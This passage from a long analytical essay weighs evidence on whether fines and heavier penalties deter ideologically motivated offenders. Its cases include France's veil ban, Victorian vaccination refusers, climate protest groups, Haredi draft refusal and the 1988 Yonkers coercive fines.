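
That claim, taken at face value, also allows a rough estimate of what defiance cost. If 1,000 women wore the veil throughout, 1,546 reports in nearly four and a half years is about one report per woman every three years. Even if every report had led to the maximum fine, the expected cost to each woman would have been about €53 a year. Becker's pF was therefore tiny, and it doesn't take a sacred value to explain why a devout woman would carry on. Some women didn't even pay their own fines, because the businessman Rachid Nekkaz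 paid for them.

### What the women did instead

*After the Ban* (Open Society Foundations, 2013) reports interviews with 35 women who had worn the veil at some point since the national debate began in 2009. Twenty-seven still wore it and eight had stopped, four of them before the ban took effect. The law played some part in seven of those eight decisions, but the women hardly mentioned the fine. They talked about arrest, strangers who might attack them or their children, and husbands and siblings who wanted the trouble to end. One said she just wanted to obey the law. The eighth woman needed a job and would have stopped anyway.

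Three of the women took up the veil after the ban came into force, but not necessarily because of it, so this is weak evidence of backfire. One, a recent convert, said the law had not affected her decision. The sociologist Agnès De Féo told The Local that the law was "a total failure", partly because people who left to fight in Syria named it as one of their reasons. Even if they were right about their motives, they were reacting to what they saw as a law against Islam, and a ban with a different penalty might have angered them just as much.

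Many of the women who kept the veil no longer broke the law very often. Of the 32 who answered the question, 26 said they went out less. Djamila, who lived in Trappes, outside Paris, told the researcher she would never take her veil off, but she mostly stayed indoors, partly because her husband would have had to pay her fines. The ban covers only public places, so a woman who stays at home is obeying it. The fine had deterred Djamila from some offences without weakening her commitment to the veil. A survey would classify her as defiant, and police records would not include the trips she avoided.

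Others wanted the confrontation. A court fined Hind Ahmas €120 in September 2011, and the BBC's *The women defying France's full-face veil ban* reports that she welcomed it because a conviction let her challenge the law in higher courts. Her fellow campaigner Kenza Drider announced a run for president the same day. The interior ministry described the persistent offenders as militant or provocative, which fits these two well enough but fits Samya, from Nice, less well. When an officer accused her of provocation, she replied that she had worn the veil for about 17 years and never had a problem before. A list of repeat fines therefore doesn't show whether a woman is an activist looking for a platform or has gone on dressing as she always did.

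The interviews probably overstate how many women carried on, because researchers looking for veiled women after a ban are likely to find those who still wear the veil. Fourteen of the 35 women had taken part in an earlier study, before the ban came into force, and nine of those 14 (64 per cent) still wore the veil. Among the 21 new recruits, 18 (86 per cent) did. Even 64 per cent could be too high, since the first study had 32 participants and a larger share of the 18 who did not return may have stopped.

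### Why the fines fell

Fines under France's ban on covering the face in public dropped sharply after 2014. The ministry's reply to Ménard's *Respect de la loi interdisant la dissimulation du visage dans l'espace public* gives 397 for 2014, 44 for 2017 and 23 for the first nine months of 2018, all outside the area of the Paris police. By October 2018, police had issued a total of 1,966 fines to just over 1,000 women. The last three years had added 420 fines but only about 100 new women, so most of the late fines went to people the police already knew.

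Fewer women may have worn the veil by then, or the police may have lost interest. In 2020 the deputy Bilde alleged in *Sur les violations régulières de la loi du 11 octobre 2010* that officers had instructions not to fine veiled women, for fear of disturbances. He was attacking the government and never received an answer. But a police union official had told the BBC in 2011 that his colleagues had "better things to do than hunt veiled women", and the ministry accepted that its counts captured only part of the practice.

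The same union official said that women generally removed their veils when asked and that officers rarely had to report them. Yet 95 per cent of the checks in the 2015 count ended in a fine. Both can be true only if officers did not record most of the peaceful encounters. If so, the official figures over-represent the women who refused.

The answer to Ciotti's question put findings of guilt at 255 for 2017, nearly six times the 44 police fines outside Paris. Delays between report and judgment may explain some of the gap, as may Parisian cases and people wearing other kinds of mask (men received 22 of the 371 convictions in 2011 and 2012). Whatever the explanation, the fall to 44 fines is poor evidence that nine-tenths of the remaining wearers had given up.

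### Vaccination fines in Victorian England

French courts seldom faced an open refusal to pay. When a judge offered women a choice between a fine and a citizenship course, most preferred to pay. In England, many parents who refused to vaccinate their children against smallpox also refused to pay the fine. According to Regional Historian (2021), the law required vaccination within three months of birth and set a fine of 20 shillings. Parents who did not pay faced up to three months in prison or the seizure of their goods.

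The authorities could prosecute a parent again if the child stayed unvaccinated. *The Vaccination Acts*, in Hansard, the official record of Parliament, describes the case of Charles Hayward of Ashford in Kent, whom magistrates fined 37 times between May 1885 and February 1889, about once every five weeks. The fines totalled £63 2s 6d, an average of 34 shillings each. The penalty was 20 shillings, so the total probably included court costs. The MP who described the case opposed compulsory vaccination and naturally picked an extreme example. Hayward's case shows that a long series of fines can fail to make one person comply, but other parents in Ashford may have given in after their first fine.

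Leicester was the centre of resistance to compulsory vaccination, and on 23 March 1885 protesters marched through the town grouped by the penalty they had received. According to Papers Past's *Anti-Compulsory Vaccination Demonstration at Leicester*, people who had served between seven and thirty days in prison went first, followed by parents whose goods officials had seized, and then those who had paid what the report calls "conscience fines". Who Do You Think You Are? Magazine adds that the second group was larger than the first, so most of the refusers on the march had lost goods or money rather than gone to prison.

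The order of the procession suggests that the movement admired refusal more than payment, much as Lai's theory of costly signals would predict. But some parents in the second group may have been too poor to pay, and many working-class communities thought the authorities were singling them out.

The size of the crowd doesn't help establish a rate, because estimates run from 40,000 to 200,000 and most of those people were presumably sympathisers who had never faced prosecution. Two statements in Hansard don't help either, since neither gives a figure. In February 1885 a minister conceded that a "large number of persons" in Leicester, Keighley, Dewsbury and other towns were in default, and two years later an MP called the Acts "practically a dead letter" in Leicester.

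A vaccination rate would be more useful than a list of convictions because it includes the parents who obeyed, but it would not measure defiance on its own. The fourth group in the Leicester march were members of the Board of Guardians, the local body in charge of enforcing the Acts, who opposed doing so. Where such people are in control, a parent can ignore the law without expecting a fine. The minister also noted that these towns had seen no recent smallpox epidemic, which gave parents less reason to vaccinate whatever they thought of the law. In 1898, Parliament let conscientious objectors apply for an exemption.

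### "Jail, no bail"

In 1961, American civil rights activists adopted a policy of refusing to pay fines. On 31 January, police in Rock Hill, South Carolina, arrested ten Black protesters at a whites-only lunch counter. The court gave them a choice of a $100 fine or 30 days of hard labour. Nine chose the labour and one paid. The reasoning behind the policy was partly financial. Bail and fines drained the movement's funds and went to the authorities that enforced segregation. Jailing protesters cost those authorities money and attracted reporters.

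Nine out of ten is a very high rate of refusal, but these were committed activists who had agreed on the tactic beforehand, and the figure does not measure reoffending. The nine's choice is still more informative than paying $100 and protesting again, which may only show that a protester can afford the fine. Supporters could probably have raised the money, so those who chose a month's hard labour instead must have seen some value in going to jail. Randall Terry, the founder of the anti-abortion group Operation Rescue, later chose jail over a fine too.

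Even committed people did not always stick to the policy. Police in Jackson, Mississippi, arrested more than 300 Freedom Riders that year for challenging segregation in bus travel. Many refused bail at first but posted it after some weeks to keep their right to appeal. A count of prisoners refusing bail would have been far higher in the first week than two months later.

### Repeat arrests in Insulate Britain

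In August 2021, the climate group Insulate Britain demanded that the government commit at once to insulating social housing (Grout 2024, *Insulate Britain Sentencing Remarks*). Its supporters then began to sit down on motorways and other major roads. By the time criminal charges were brought, police had made 857 arrests of 174 people, an average of 4.9 each, according to The Independent's *Insulate Britain says 117 supporters have been charged over road block protests*. An earlier count in the Big Issue, of 770 arrests of 161 people, gives almost the same average.

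Insulate Britain said that some of those who kept returning had been arrested 10 to 15 times in 18 days of roadblocks. If nobody was arrested more than 15 times, the share arrested more than once was somewhere between 28 per cent (49 of the 174 people) and 100 per cent.

The Big Issue figure is unusual in that it covers everyone who, by the group's own account, had taken part. It therefore includes participants who dropped out after one arrest, whom a file of convictions might miss. People who considered joining but were put off by the prospect of arrest are still not counted.

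However, these numbers are weak evidence about money penalties because they count arrests, not fines. Before the charges, the activists had faced only civil action, in which courts banned the protests by injunction and jailed 14 people for ignoring the ban. A protester arrested for the tenth time in three weeks had usually not yet been fined for the first arrest. The high average shows that arrest and release did not stop a determined group over a few weeks, but it doesn't show whether a fine after the first arrest would have.

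### Draft refusers in Israel

Israel is the only one of these cases with a count of people who obeyed. Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) men who studied full-time in yeshivas, or religious seminaries, were long exempt from military service. The Jerusalem Post explains that when the exemptions lapsed, the High Court held that the state could no longer pay benefits tied to that status. Men who were now liable but did not enlist lost several of these benefits, starting with subsidised daycare. Unlike a fine, these sanctions do not require the state to collect anything, so a man cannot refuse to pay, and there is no hearing at which he could speak out against the penalty.

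Enlistment then rose. The figures below come from The Jerusalem Post's *Why more haredi men are choosing to enlist despite rabbinic opposition*, except those for the last two years, which come from an official review reported in the Post's *Attorney-General*.

| Period | Ultra-Orthodox men enlisting |
|---|---|
| Yearly, before the war that began in October 2023 | about 1,700 |
| First year of the war | about 2,200 |
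| July 2024 to June 2025 | 2,811 |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | 4,298 |

About 14,000 ultra-Orthodox men reach draft age each year, so the latest figure equals 31 per cent of that number. Something persuaded many men to enlist while leading rabbis hardened their opposition and protesters chanted that it was better to die.

Officials credited four changes: the army had sent draft orders to the whole eligible population, the state had cut personal benefits, police had arrested some refusers, and the army had opened units suited to religious recruits. All four came within about two years, and their effects can't be separated using the figures. The Jerusalem Post's analysis suggests that sanctions mainly influenced men who were not set on a life of full-time study. That is plausible, and it would mean the sanctions had little effect on the most committed. The Israel Democracy Institute's *12 Necessary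 Changes for the Government's Conscription Bill (Amendment 26)* notes that the measures had been credited with doubling ultra-Orthodox enlistment in 2024. That is hard to reconcile with the army's own figure of roughly 1,800 for the year, hardly more than before the war.

Refusal also seems to have grown. Ynet's *71,000 draft evaders, 80% ultra-Orthodox* described a sharp jump in evaders alongside the rise in recruits. The Jerusalem Post's *Attorney-General urges High Court to impose further restrictions on haredi draft evaders* reported that by September 2026, 110,330 people were either evaders or under orders to enlist after skipping the preliminary procedures. But the army would record more evaders if it sent out more draft orders, even if men were no less willing to serve. The ultra-Orthodox share is also uncertain. Military officials put it at about four-fifths, or 88,000 men, while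 The Yeshiva World's *Attorney General Reports 67,230 Chareidim Facing Draft Enforcement, Urges Additional Sanctions* gives a figure more than 20,000 lower.

Many of these men had lost little or nothing. The Israel Democracy Institute calculated in *Early Childhood Daycare Subsidies in Israel in Different Sectors* that ending daycare subsidies for the households of men who should have been serving would reduce eligibility among ultra-Orthodox families only from 70 to 59 per cent. The Bank of Israel pointed out that if men lost housing benefits only until they turned 26, they could get around the penalty by waiting until then. Some sanctions had not begun. The Supreme Court told officials in April 2026 to tie housing discounts and daycare subsidies to draft status, according to JNS's *Israeli Supreme Court orders concrete measures against Haredi draft evaders*. In November it was still waiting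 for a minister to decide whether to remove property tax discounts, according to The Yeshiva World's *High Court Hands Sa’ar 30 Days To Decide On Stripping Arnona Discounts*.

In a letter to parliament, reported in *Increasing Haredi IDF enlistment requires strong sanctions* (2025), the Finance Ministry warned that sanctions would work only if they took a significant part of a household's income, lasted a long time and could not be offset by other funders. Few of the sanctions in force by mid-2026 met all three conditions, so some of the men who still refused to enlist had not faced a heavy and certain loss.

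### The five cases compared

The shares below measure different things, and averaging them would be meaningless.

| Case | Penalty | Population | Share repeating or refusing | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French face-covering ban | Fine of up to €150 | 305 people whom police checked, May 2011 to November 2012 | 26 per cent were repeat offenders | Women who gave up the veil, stayed at home or unveiled when asked |
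| Vaccination refusal in England | 20-shilling fine, then prison or seizure of goods | Parents whom the authorities prosecuted, mainly in the 1880s | Unknown; one man had 37 fines | Parents who obeyed, and towns where enforcement lapsed |
| "Jail, no bail", Rock Hill | $100 fine or 30 days' hard labour | Ten protesters, 1961 | Nine of ten refused to pay; reoffending not known | Activists who had agreed on the tactic in advance |
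| Insulate Britain | Arrest, with prison for some who broke injunctions | 174 people whom police arrested, from autumn 2021 | At least 28 per cent had more than one arrest | Most arrests came before any money penalty |
| Ultra-Orthodox draft refusal in Israel | Loss of benefits, with some arrests | About 14,000 men reaching draft age each year | Enlistment in 2025–26 fell short of a year's intake by about 69 per cent | Several policies changed together, and many refusers lost no benefits |

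## Do heavier penalties reduce protest?

Finding out whether heavier penalties reduce protest requires comparing people who faced different penalties, or periods before and after the penalties changed, which counts of repeat offenders cannot do. Researchers have surveyed activists, run experiments and tracked crimes month by month. Governments in Britain, Australia and Canada have also sharply increased penalties for protest since 2021. Some of the evidence suggests that heavier penalties deter protest, and some that they provoke more of it, but very little isolates the effect of financial penalties.

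### A survey of Extinction Rebellion supporters

The best evidence that penalties backfire comes from Davies-Rommetveit, Douch and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional responses to state repression predict collective climate action intentions*. In December 2024 and January 2025, Extinction Rebellion UK, a climate group known for blocking roads, invited 160,103 mailing-list subscribers to take their survey. Of these, 1,662 opened it and 1,375 gave usable answers. Respondents said whether they had ever experienced surveillance, arrest, a fine or jail as climate protesters, and scored one point for each that they had.

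They also rated, from 1 to 5, their willingness to take part in five lawful actions, such as demonstrations and petitions, and seven that break rules, such as blocking streets or damaging property. Average willingness was 4.1 for lawful action and 2.3 for rule-breaking. The researchers compared people with similar past activity in the group, concern about the climate, attachment to the movement and belief that protest works. Each extra kind of penalty was associated with 0.33 points more willingness to break rules. Someone who had been both arrested and fined would therefore score about two-thirds of a point higher than a similar person who had been neither.

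Merely expecting protesters to face penalties had no direct association with either kind of action. It was associated with stronger anger, contempt and fear about how the justice system treats protesters. Anger and contempt were associated with more willingness to break rules, and fear with less. The standardised indirect associations were 0.02 through anger, 0.03 through contempt and -0.03 through fear, so they nearly cancelled out.

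People who had already experienced penalties were slightly less afraid, perhaps because a first arrest teaches activists that they can cope with the consequences. But the difference in fear accounts for only about 0.01 of an association of roughly 0.3.

The headline figure combines fines with the other penalties. In the study's supplement, Davies-Rommetveit and colleagues also tested each penalty separately.

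| Penalty experienced | Share of respondents | Difference in willingness to break rules | Difference in willingness to protest lawfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | 34% | +0.37 | +0.03 (not significant) |
| Arrest | 13% | +0.67 | −0.18 |
| Fine | 7% | +0.66 | −0.29 |
| Jail | 1% | +1.00 | −0.34 (not significant) |

The figures for fines and arrests are almost the same, probably because they describe many of the same people. A protester usually has to be caught before a court can impose a fine. The researchers never put both penalties into one calculation, so the 0.66 can't be attributed to the fines. The sample is also small for this purpose, since 7 per cent is only about 96 people and 1 per cent about 14.

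The last column shows that people who had faced consequences for past protests were less willing to protest lawfully. This does not support the hope that fines will move activists from blockades to marches. For the combined score, the drop appeared only among respondents under 63, the median age of the sample.

### Which came first, the fine or the willingness?

An alternative explanation is that people who were already willing to break rules are the ones who get arrested and fined. Davies-Rommetveit and colleagues tried to allow for this by controlling for past activity, but they measured attending and organising events, outreach, office volunteering and online activism. Someone who had only marched could therefore get the same score as someone who had glued themselves to a road. The person who had broken the law would be more likely both to have been fined and to be willing to offend again.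 This could produce the whole association even if no penalty had changed anyone's mind.

The researchers acknowledge that a survey taken at one point in time cannot establish cause, and that theirs measured intentions rather than behaviour. Another problem is that fewer than 1 per cent of subscribers took part, and anyone who had left the mailing list after a frightening court case could not have answered. Of those who answered, 44 per cent were retired and so had no employer to worry about.

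The study shows that many people whom the state has penalised remain willing to break the law, so a single fine can't be relied on to end an activist's career. It provides much weaker evidence that the fine made them more willing, and the paper's conclusion that repression has a "galvanizing effect" goes further than its data support.

### Experiments with invented news

An experiment can rule out that alternative by randomly choosing who learns about harsh treatment. Dono, Ayanian and Tausch did this in *A fight against all odds*, first with 169 people in Britain, mostly young and recruited through universities and social media, and then with 267 British adults with an average age of 41. Some read an invented article in which police handled climate protesters aggressively under a deliberate new approach. Others read that the police had been respectful and escorted the protesters. A second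 article presented climate protest as either effective or ineffective.

The harsher article convinced readers that protest was riskier, but it did not change their willingness to protest, lawfully or unlawfully, in either experiment. It did make them angrier. In the first experiment, average moral outrage was 4.22 out of 5 after the harsh article and 2.63 after the mild one. In the second, the averages were 3.38 and 2.72.

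Dono and colleagues conclude that repression increases protest indirectly, by causing outrage that makes people more willing to act. The researchers assigned the articles at random, which tests whether repression causes outrage but not whether outrage makes people more willing to protest. People who are easily outraged about the treatment of protesters may already have been keener to protest. The researchers' calculation implies that outrage should have raised willingness to protest lawfully by 0.56 points in the first experiment. The two groups did not differ overall, so either something cancelled that increase or outrage has less influence than the calculation suggests.

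Doubts about whether protesting makes a difference could have cancelled it. In the first experiment, the harsh article weakened people's belief that their own contribution mattered, and in the second, their belief that protest builds a movement. Both experiments were also too small to detect a slight effect on willingness.

The outrage was strongest among readers who identified with the climate movement. In the second experiment, the harsh article raised outrage by 1.19 points among strong identifiers and 0.48 among weak ones. But the strong identifiers did not become significantly more willing to act than the others did. The article was about rough policing, which many people find offensive in itself. A fine that a magistrate imposes after a hearing might cause less outrage or less fear, and the experiments can't show which.

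### Radical environmentalists in the United States

Carson, Dugan and Yang (2019), in *A Comprehensive Application of Rational Choice Theory*, counted offences instead of asking people about their intentions. They collected data on 965 illegal acts by American environmental and animal rights radicals between 1989 and 2011. Most were property crimes, and 189 met their definition of terrorism. They then sorted federal actions by the term in Becker's equation that each should affect.

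Six prominent prosecutions and police operations served as a measure of the likelihood of punishment. One was Operation Backfire, a 2005 crackdown on a cell of arsonists and saboteurs known as the Family. Six laws that increased penalties, including the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act of 2006, served as a measure of the severity of punishment. Each additional prosecution or operation was associated with a 38 per cent lower rate of incidents, while the laws made no detectable difference.

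Taken at face value, this finding supports the view that the chance of a penalty matters more than its size, and suggests that raising the maximum fine would do little to reduce offending. But the laws covered prison as well as financial penalties, and the study did not measure fines separately. A handful of laws over 23 years is also too few to rule out a modest effect.

The 38 per cent finding about prosecutions is less secure than it sounds. Incidents peaked in 2001, but five of the six prosecutions and operations came in 2004 or later, so their running total rose while offending was already falling. Carson and colleagues controlled for a steady trend and for differences between presidencies, but those controls would not fully capture a rise followed by a fall. The association was not significant in a simpler test that compared only the prosecutions and operations with incidents. The data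 for the final years also include only terrorist attacks.

Even if the prosecutions did reduce offending, the cause may have been incapacitation rather than deterrence, because Operation Backfire put active saboteurs in prison.

This study and the British survey conflict less than they seem to. A run of convictions can change how saboteurs who work at night estimate the risk, because they expect to escape, but it has little effect on the estimates of open protesters, who already expect arrest. Policy also affected the number of incidents, which rose by about 19 per cent each time federal officials acted against the environment, for instance by proposing weaker protections. The same government can therefore reduce radicals' opportunities to offend while giving them more reason to do so.

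### Injunctions and costs on British motorways

In September 2021 Insulate Britain began blocking the M25, the motorway around London, and its supporters returned to the roads after repeated arrests. National Highways, the state-owned company that runs the road, obtained an injunction on 21 September. Anyone who broke it risked prison and an unlimited fine. Cotter (2023), in *The National Highways Limited v Persons Unknown & Anor*, records that protesters burned copies of the order, 52 people blocked the motorway in defiance of it, and the group published an article headed "Injunction? What injunction?" About 60 people disrupted traffic again on 2 November.

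The threat of an unlimited fine did not stop the campaign within its first six weeks. On 17 November the High Court dealt with the first contempt cases. According to the Law Gazette, it jailed nine people for three to six months and ordered them to pay costs of £5,000 each. By the following May, a judge had accepted that the motorway protests had not recurred in 2022.

Prison may well have contributed to this apparent drop, but the last motorway protest that Cotter describes took place two weeks before the first prison sentences. In February 2022 Insulate Britain also joined forces with Just Stop Oil, a newer group that concentrated on oil terminals and similar sites, so some of the drop was a change of target. By November 2022 Just Stop Oil activists were climbing the gantries over the M25.

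Most of the money at stake came from costs orders. National Highways dropped its claim for damages but asked the people named in its injunctions to pay its legal bills. It said it wanted to protect public funds and dissuade people from protesting on fast roads (National Highways, 2023). Highways News' *Law firm seeking to recover M25 climate protest costs* reports that the law firm DLA Piper sought more than £1 million from activists for its work on behalf of National Highways and the rail company HS2. The claims included £75,000 for one hearing, and courts had granted hundreds of thousands of pounds.

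These bills are a poor test of whether money deters. National Highways had not enforced any of them by mid-2023 and considered defendants' finances when it agreed payment terms, so they can have had little budget effect by then. Their price effect also differs from that of a fine, which rises with each new offence. Someone who already owes a share of the legal bill owes no more for protesting again unless they cause further proceedings, so only the risk of a new contempt case can deter them.

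A newcomer has more to fear from legal costs, because a single arrest near a motorway could be enough to make someone a defendant. Just Stop Oil's *Victory at Royal Courts of Justice* complains that "astronomical" costs fall on named people who have never broken an injunction. National Highways replied that it named people because it had evidence, usually from the police, that they had protested on or near its roads. That evidence was sometimes weak. One of the 133 defendants in May 2022 explained that she had been filming the protesters for a media project, and prosecutors had already dropped their case against her.

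Courts have continued to make costs orders since then. In an order published by Essex County Council (2025), the court required 26 named people to pay 60 per cent of the reasonable costs of another injunction case. Only one of them had a lawyer at the hearing, and none of the others appeared. They may have stayed away in defiance, but they could just as easily have been unable to afford a lawyer or afraid of increasing the bill.

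### Why Just Stop Oil stopped

*The 'Just Stop Oil' protests*, published by the think tank Policy Exchange in November 2022, argued that British penalties were too light. It said that police kept arresting the same people and that courts gave them small fines, which donors sometimes paid. Over the next two years, Parliament widened police powers and courts imposed much longer prison sentences. In March 2025, Just Stop Oil announced it would end its campaign of direct action.

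In a statement quoted by Heart (2025), Just Stop Oil said it was ending its protests because its demand for an end to new oil and gas was now government policy. This is probably part of the reason, but the Labour government took office in July 2024 promising to issue no new licences, and the group's supporters kept protesting for months afterwards. In early 2025 they painted over Charles Darwin's grave and poured latex over a robot in a Tesla shop.

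Mel Carrington, a spokesperson for the group, gave a different reason in Index on Censorship's *Just Stop Oil climate protests feel the chill* (2025). She said that "all our most radical people are in prison" and that this had an impact. Eleven of the group's activists were in prison at the time, including Roger Hallam, a co-founder, who was serving four years for his part in planning the gantry protests. Ella Ward, aged 22, had taken part in a series of protests and been jailed before she received 18 months for planning to disrupt Manchester Airport. Penalties had not stopped Ward from wanting to protest, but she could not disrupt an airport while in prison.

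Carrington also thought that injunctions could be as intimidating as criminal charges, because people feared for their savings and jobs. Court proceedings had stopped her from renewing her house insurance, and a court had ordered another activist, Louise Lancaster, to pay £22,000 for breaching the M25 injunction. Carrington's account is some of the most direct testimony that the fear of losing money deters climate protesters, though she is one person describing other people's fears. It suggests that the threat depends on having something to lose, as Shavell's model of judgment-proof offenders predicts.

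The end of Just Stop Oil therefore supports part of Policy Exchange's argument, since heavier penalties probably helped to close down an organised campaign of open lawbreaking. But the penalty that changed most was prison, and a longer sentence both frightens people and keeps them from protesting while they serve it. The case is therefore weak evidence of what would have happened if courts had kept to fines and made them ten times larger.

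Some people who left open protest kept breaking the law. The BBC's *Just Stop Oil was policed to extinction* describes a movement that has gone "deeper underground", and Index on Censorship points to Shut The System, a group that sabotages infrastructure. Arrests at protests can fall while sabotage rises, because saboteurs try to leave before the police arrive.

### Higher maximum fines in Australia

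Two Australian states raised the maximum fine. In April 2022 New South Wales introduced penalties of up to A$22,000, two years in prison or both for disrupting major roads, ports and railways. In May 2023 South Australia raised its maximum fine for obstructing a public place from A$750 to A$50,000 and added a prison term of up to three months.

Mass arrests continued at the port of Newcastle, in New South Wales, after the new law threatened protesters with a fine of A$22,000. The port exports more coal than almost any other in the world and has attracted protests for years. Police arrested more than 60 people at a protest there in May 2016, before the law. They arrested 109 at a blockade by kayaks and small boats in November 2023 and 170 at a similar event a year later.

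The heavier penalties may still have kept some people at home. Attendance grew as the event became better known, and organisers could tell participants how to join the lawful part of the protest and leave before the police moved in. The number of arrests also depends on how long the police wait and how many boats they have. The increase from 109 to 170 arrests is not evidence that the penalties backfired either, because we don't know how many people would have come under the old law.

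A maximum fine matters to a protester only if police use the charge that carries it and courts impose something close to it. Someone who has seen friends fined a few hundred dollars will reasonably ignore the A$22,000 maximum. The effect of fines is easier to study in South Australia, because the fine there rose much more than the prison term. A useful study would compare obstruction protests there with those in neighbouring states before and after May 2023, and record the fines that courts imposed.

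### Frozen accounts in Canada

In early 2022 Canada froze protesters' bank accounts faster than a court could have fined them. Truck drivers and other opponents of Covid-19 rules had occupied the centre of Ottawa and blocked several border crossings. On 14 February the federal government declared an emergency and told banks to freeze the accounts of people taking part, with no need for a court order. Banks froze about 280 accounts containing roughly C$8 million. Police cleared the streets of Ottawa between 18 and 20 February, and the government ended the emergency on 23 February.

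The account freeze had a budget effect because it took away money for fuel, food and hotels. It could also have had a price effect if protesters expected to get their accounts back by going home. Paul Rouleau, the judge who led the public inquiry, criticised the government for not providing a clear way to get an account unfrozen after leaving. That flaw would have weakened the price effect.

The sequence of events doesn't show how much either effect mattered. Police had reopened the Ambassador Bridge, the most important of the blocked crossings, the day before the emergency began, so the freeze could not have ended that blockade. In Ottawa, a large police operation with nearly 200 arrests came only four days after the order. Some drivers may have left because of the freeze, and others because they expected the police or had spent three weeks sleeping in their trucks in winter.

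Rouleau concluded in 2023 that the government had met the legal test for declaring an emergency. The Federal Court disagreed in January 2024. It found that the declaration was unreasonable and that the financial measures breached the right against unreasonable search, and the Federal Court of Appeal upheld its decision in January 2026. The courts ruled on whether the freeze was lawful, not whether it worked. Their rulings would make it harder for a future government to use a freeze so quickly, and speed was the main difference between the freeze and a fine.

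### How both sides can be right

Supporters of heavier penalties can cite the end of Just Stop Oil and the decline of American eco-sabotage, while opponents can cite the Extinction Rebellion survey and the crowds at Newcastle. Both may be right about the facts, because a penalty can affect a movement's committed members and its occasional supporters differently.

Suppose 100 committed members each break the law five times a year and 300 occasional supporters each do so once, for a total of 800 offences by 400 people. The state then raises the fine. The committed members are angry and offend six times each, while 200 of the occasional supporters stop, leaving 700 offences by 200 people. A researcher who interviews the committed members finds a 20 per cent increase in their offences. The police find that total offences have fallen by an eighth, and a journalist at the next protest finds half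 as many participants. If the committed members had offended eight times each, the total would have risen to 900 even with half as many people taking part.

A movement can also seem to become more radical when none of its members have changed their views. Suppose a mailing list has 100 committed members, who rate their willingness to break the law at 4 out of 5, and 300 occasional supporters, who rate theirs at 2. The average is 2.5. If 200 of the occasional supporters leave the list, the average rises to 3. Surveys taken before and after would suggest that the movement had become more radical, although the only change was that some of the more cautious people left. Researchers can avoid this mistake only by following the same people over time, including those who drop out.

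The evidence that penalties keep occasional supporters away is weaker than this example might suggest. It consists mainly of Carrington's account of people's fears and the survey's association between fear and lower willingness. In the experiment with ordinary British adults, reading about harsh policing did not reduce willingness to protest, although most of them may have had no plans to protest anyway. The survey also doesn't show that the most devoted members harden most, since Davies-Rommetveit and colleagues found that the association between past penalties and rule-breaking was no stronger among people who identified more closely with the movement.

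If newcomers do stay away, much of the effect will come later. For example, a movement might lose ten of its 100 committed members each year, as people give up or go to prison, while one in 30 occasional supporters becomes committed. If it has 300 occasional supporters, ten become committed each year and replace those who leave. If it has only 100, about three become committed, and the committed group shrinks by about seven a year. For the first year or two, an observer would see an angrier and busier movement and might conclude that the fines had failed.

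## What happens when a court adds money every day until the person obeys?

A coercive fine grows each day that someone refuses to obey a court order, whereas most of the fines described so far punished people for something they had already done. The chance of the penalty (p in Becker's formula) is close to 1 because the judge already knows who is refusing. The person can also stop the fine from growing any day by obeying. If money can change what ideological offenders do, coercive fines should change it.

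### The rules for coercing someone

Judges use coercive fines, and sometimes jail, against people in civil contempt. In *United States v. United Mine Workers* (1947), which arose from a coal strike, the US Supreme Court held that a judge must consider how likely a sanction is to produce obedience and, when setting a fine, what the person can afford. The U.S. government's *Brief For The United States In Opposition*, which defended fines on the city of Yonkers, cites the case on the first point and acknowledges that courts must use the least power that will achieve the result.

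A judge can jail a witness who refuses to testify, but only to change the witness's mind. If it becomes clear that jail will never do so, the confinement has become punishment, and the judge must release the witness. This rule favours the most stubborn witnesses, because one who is wavering stays in jail as long as another month might work. It also gives every witness a reason to seem immovable, so a judge cannot assume that a declaration of principle is sincere.

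How the fine grows also matters. Suppose that someone values each day of defiance at 50,000. A flat fine of 1,000 a day will not make them obey as long as they can pay it, because they face the same choice every day. A fine that starts at 100 and doubles daily reaches 51,200 on the tenth day. Someone who values each day at a million holds out only until the fifteenth. Within a few weeks, a doubling fine therefore exceeds the limit of almost anyone who has one and can still pay.

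Courts must also decide what to do with the debt once the person obeys. If they cancel it, the person has more reason to obey each day but little reason to hurry, since obeying later would also erase the debt. If they collect it, the money already owed doesn't affect whether the person obeys next, because the person owes it either way.

### Yonkers, 1988

In 1985 the federal judge Leonard Sand found that Yonkers, a city of almost 200,000 people just north of New York, had deliberately segregated its housing and schools for 40 years. He later ordered the city to allow subsidised housing in white neighbourhoods. In January 1988 the council voted 5–2 for a settlement in which the city promised to pass the necessary ordinance within 90 days. White residents were furious, and the council backed out.

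On 26 July Sand gave the council until 1 August to act. If it refused, the city would pay $100 for the first day, and the fine would double every day. Each councillor who voted no would pay $500 a day and go to jail after ten days. The council refused by 4 votes to 3. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Yonkers Defies U.S. Judge on Housing Order*, residents shouted "Traitor!" and "Judas!" at the councillors who voted to obey.

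An appeals court suspended the sanctions on 9 August. It upheld them on 26 August but capped the city's fine at $1 million a day from the fifteenth day.

| Day of the fine | Fine for that day, without the limit | Total, without the limit | Total, with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| 7 | $6,400 | $12,700 | $12,700 |
| 14 | $819,200 | $1,638,300 | $1,638,300 |
| 15 | $1,638,400 | $3,276,700 | $2,638,300 |
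| 21 | $104,857,600 | $209,715,100 | $8,638,300 |
| 28 | $13,421,772,800 | $26,843,545,500 | $15,638,300 |

Without the limit of $1 million a day, the total fines would have passed the city's annual budget of $337 million on day 22. Justice Thurgood Marshall recounts in *Spallone v. U.S.*, the U.S. Supreme Court's 1988 decision on whether to suspend the fines again, that the appeals court considered $1 million a day reasonable for a city of that size. But even the limited fine was more than the city's average daily budget of about $923,000.

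On 1 September the Supreme Court suspended the personal fines and the threat of jail while the councillors appealed, but refused to suspend the city's fine. Eight days later the council passed the ordinance 5 to 2. Nicholas Longo and Peter Chema had changed their votes, and Henry Spallone and Edward Fagan still voted no.

### How much Yonkers owed and how much it paid

The newspaper figures look inconsistent because the appeal suspended the fines. The Los Angeles Times' *Crippling Fines to Resume* reports that the city had paid $12,700 before the suspension, which is the total for seven days. Newspapers list the eighth day's fine of $12,800 under both 9 August and 2 September because the count resumed where it had left off. The $192,000 due on 6 September covers the four days of the holiday weekend.

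The fines up to 8 September total $1,638,300. The Supreme Court dates the final vote to 9 September and describes the daily fine as approaching $1 million. Snider (1988), in *Housing-Bias Decision in Yonkers May Hold Lesson for Other Cities*, dates it to 10 September and says the fine had reached $1 million. The accounts differ on whether to count the fifteenth day, which would bring the total to $2,638,300.

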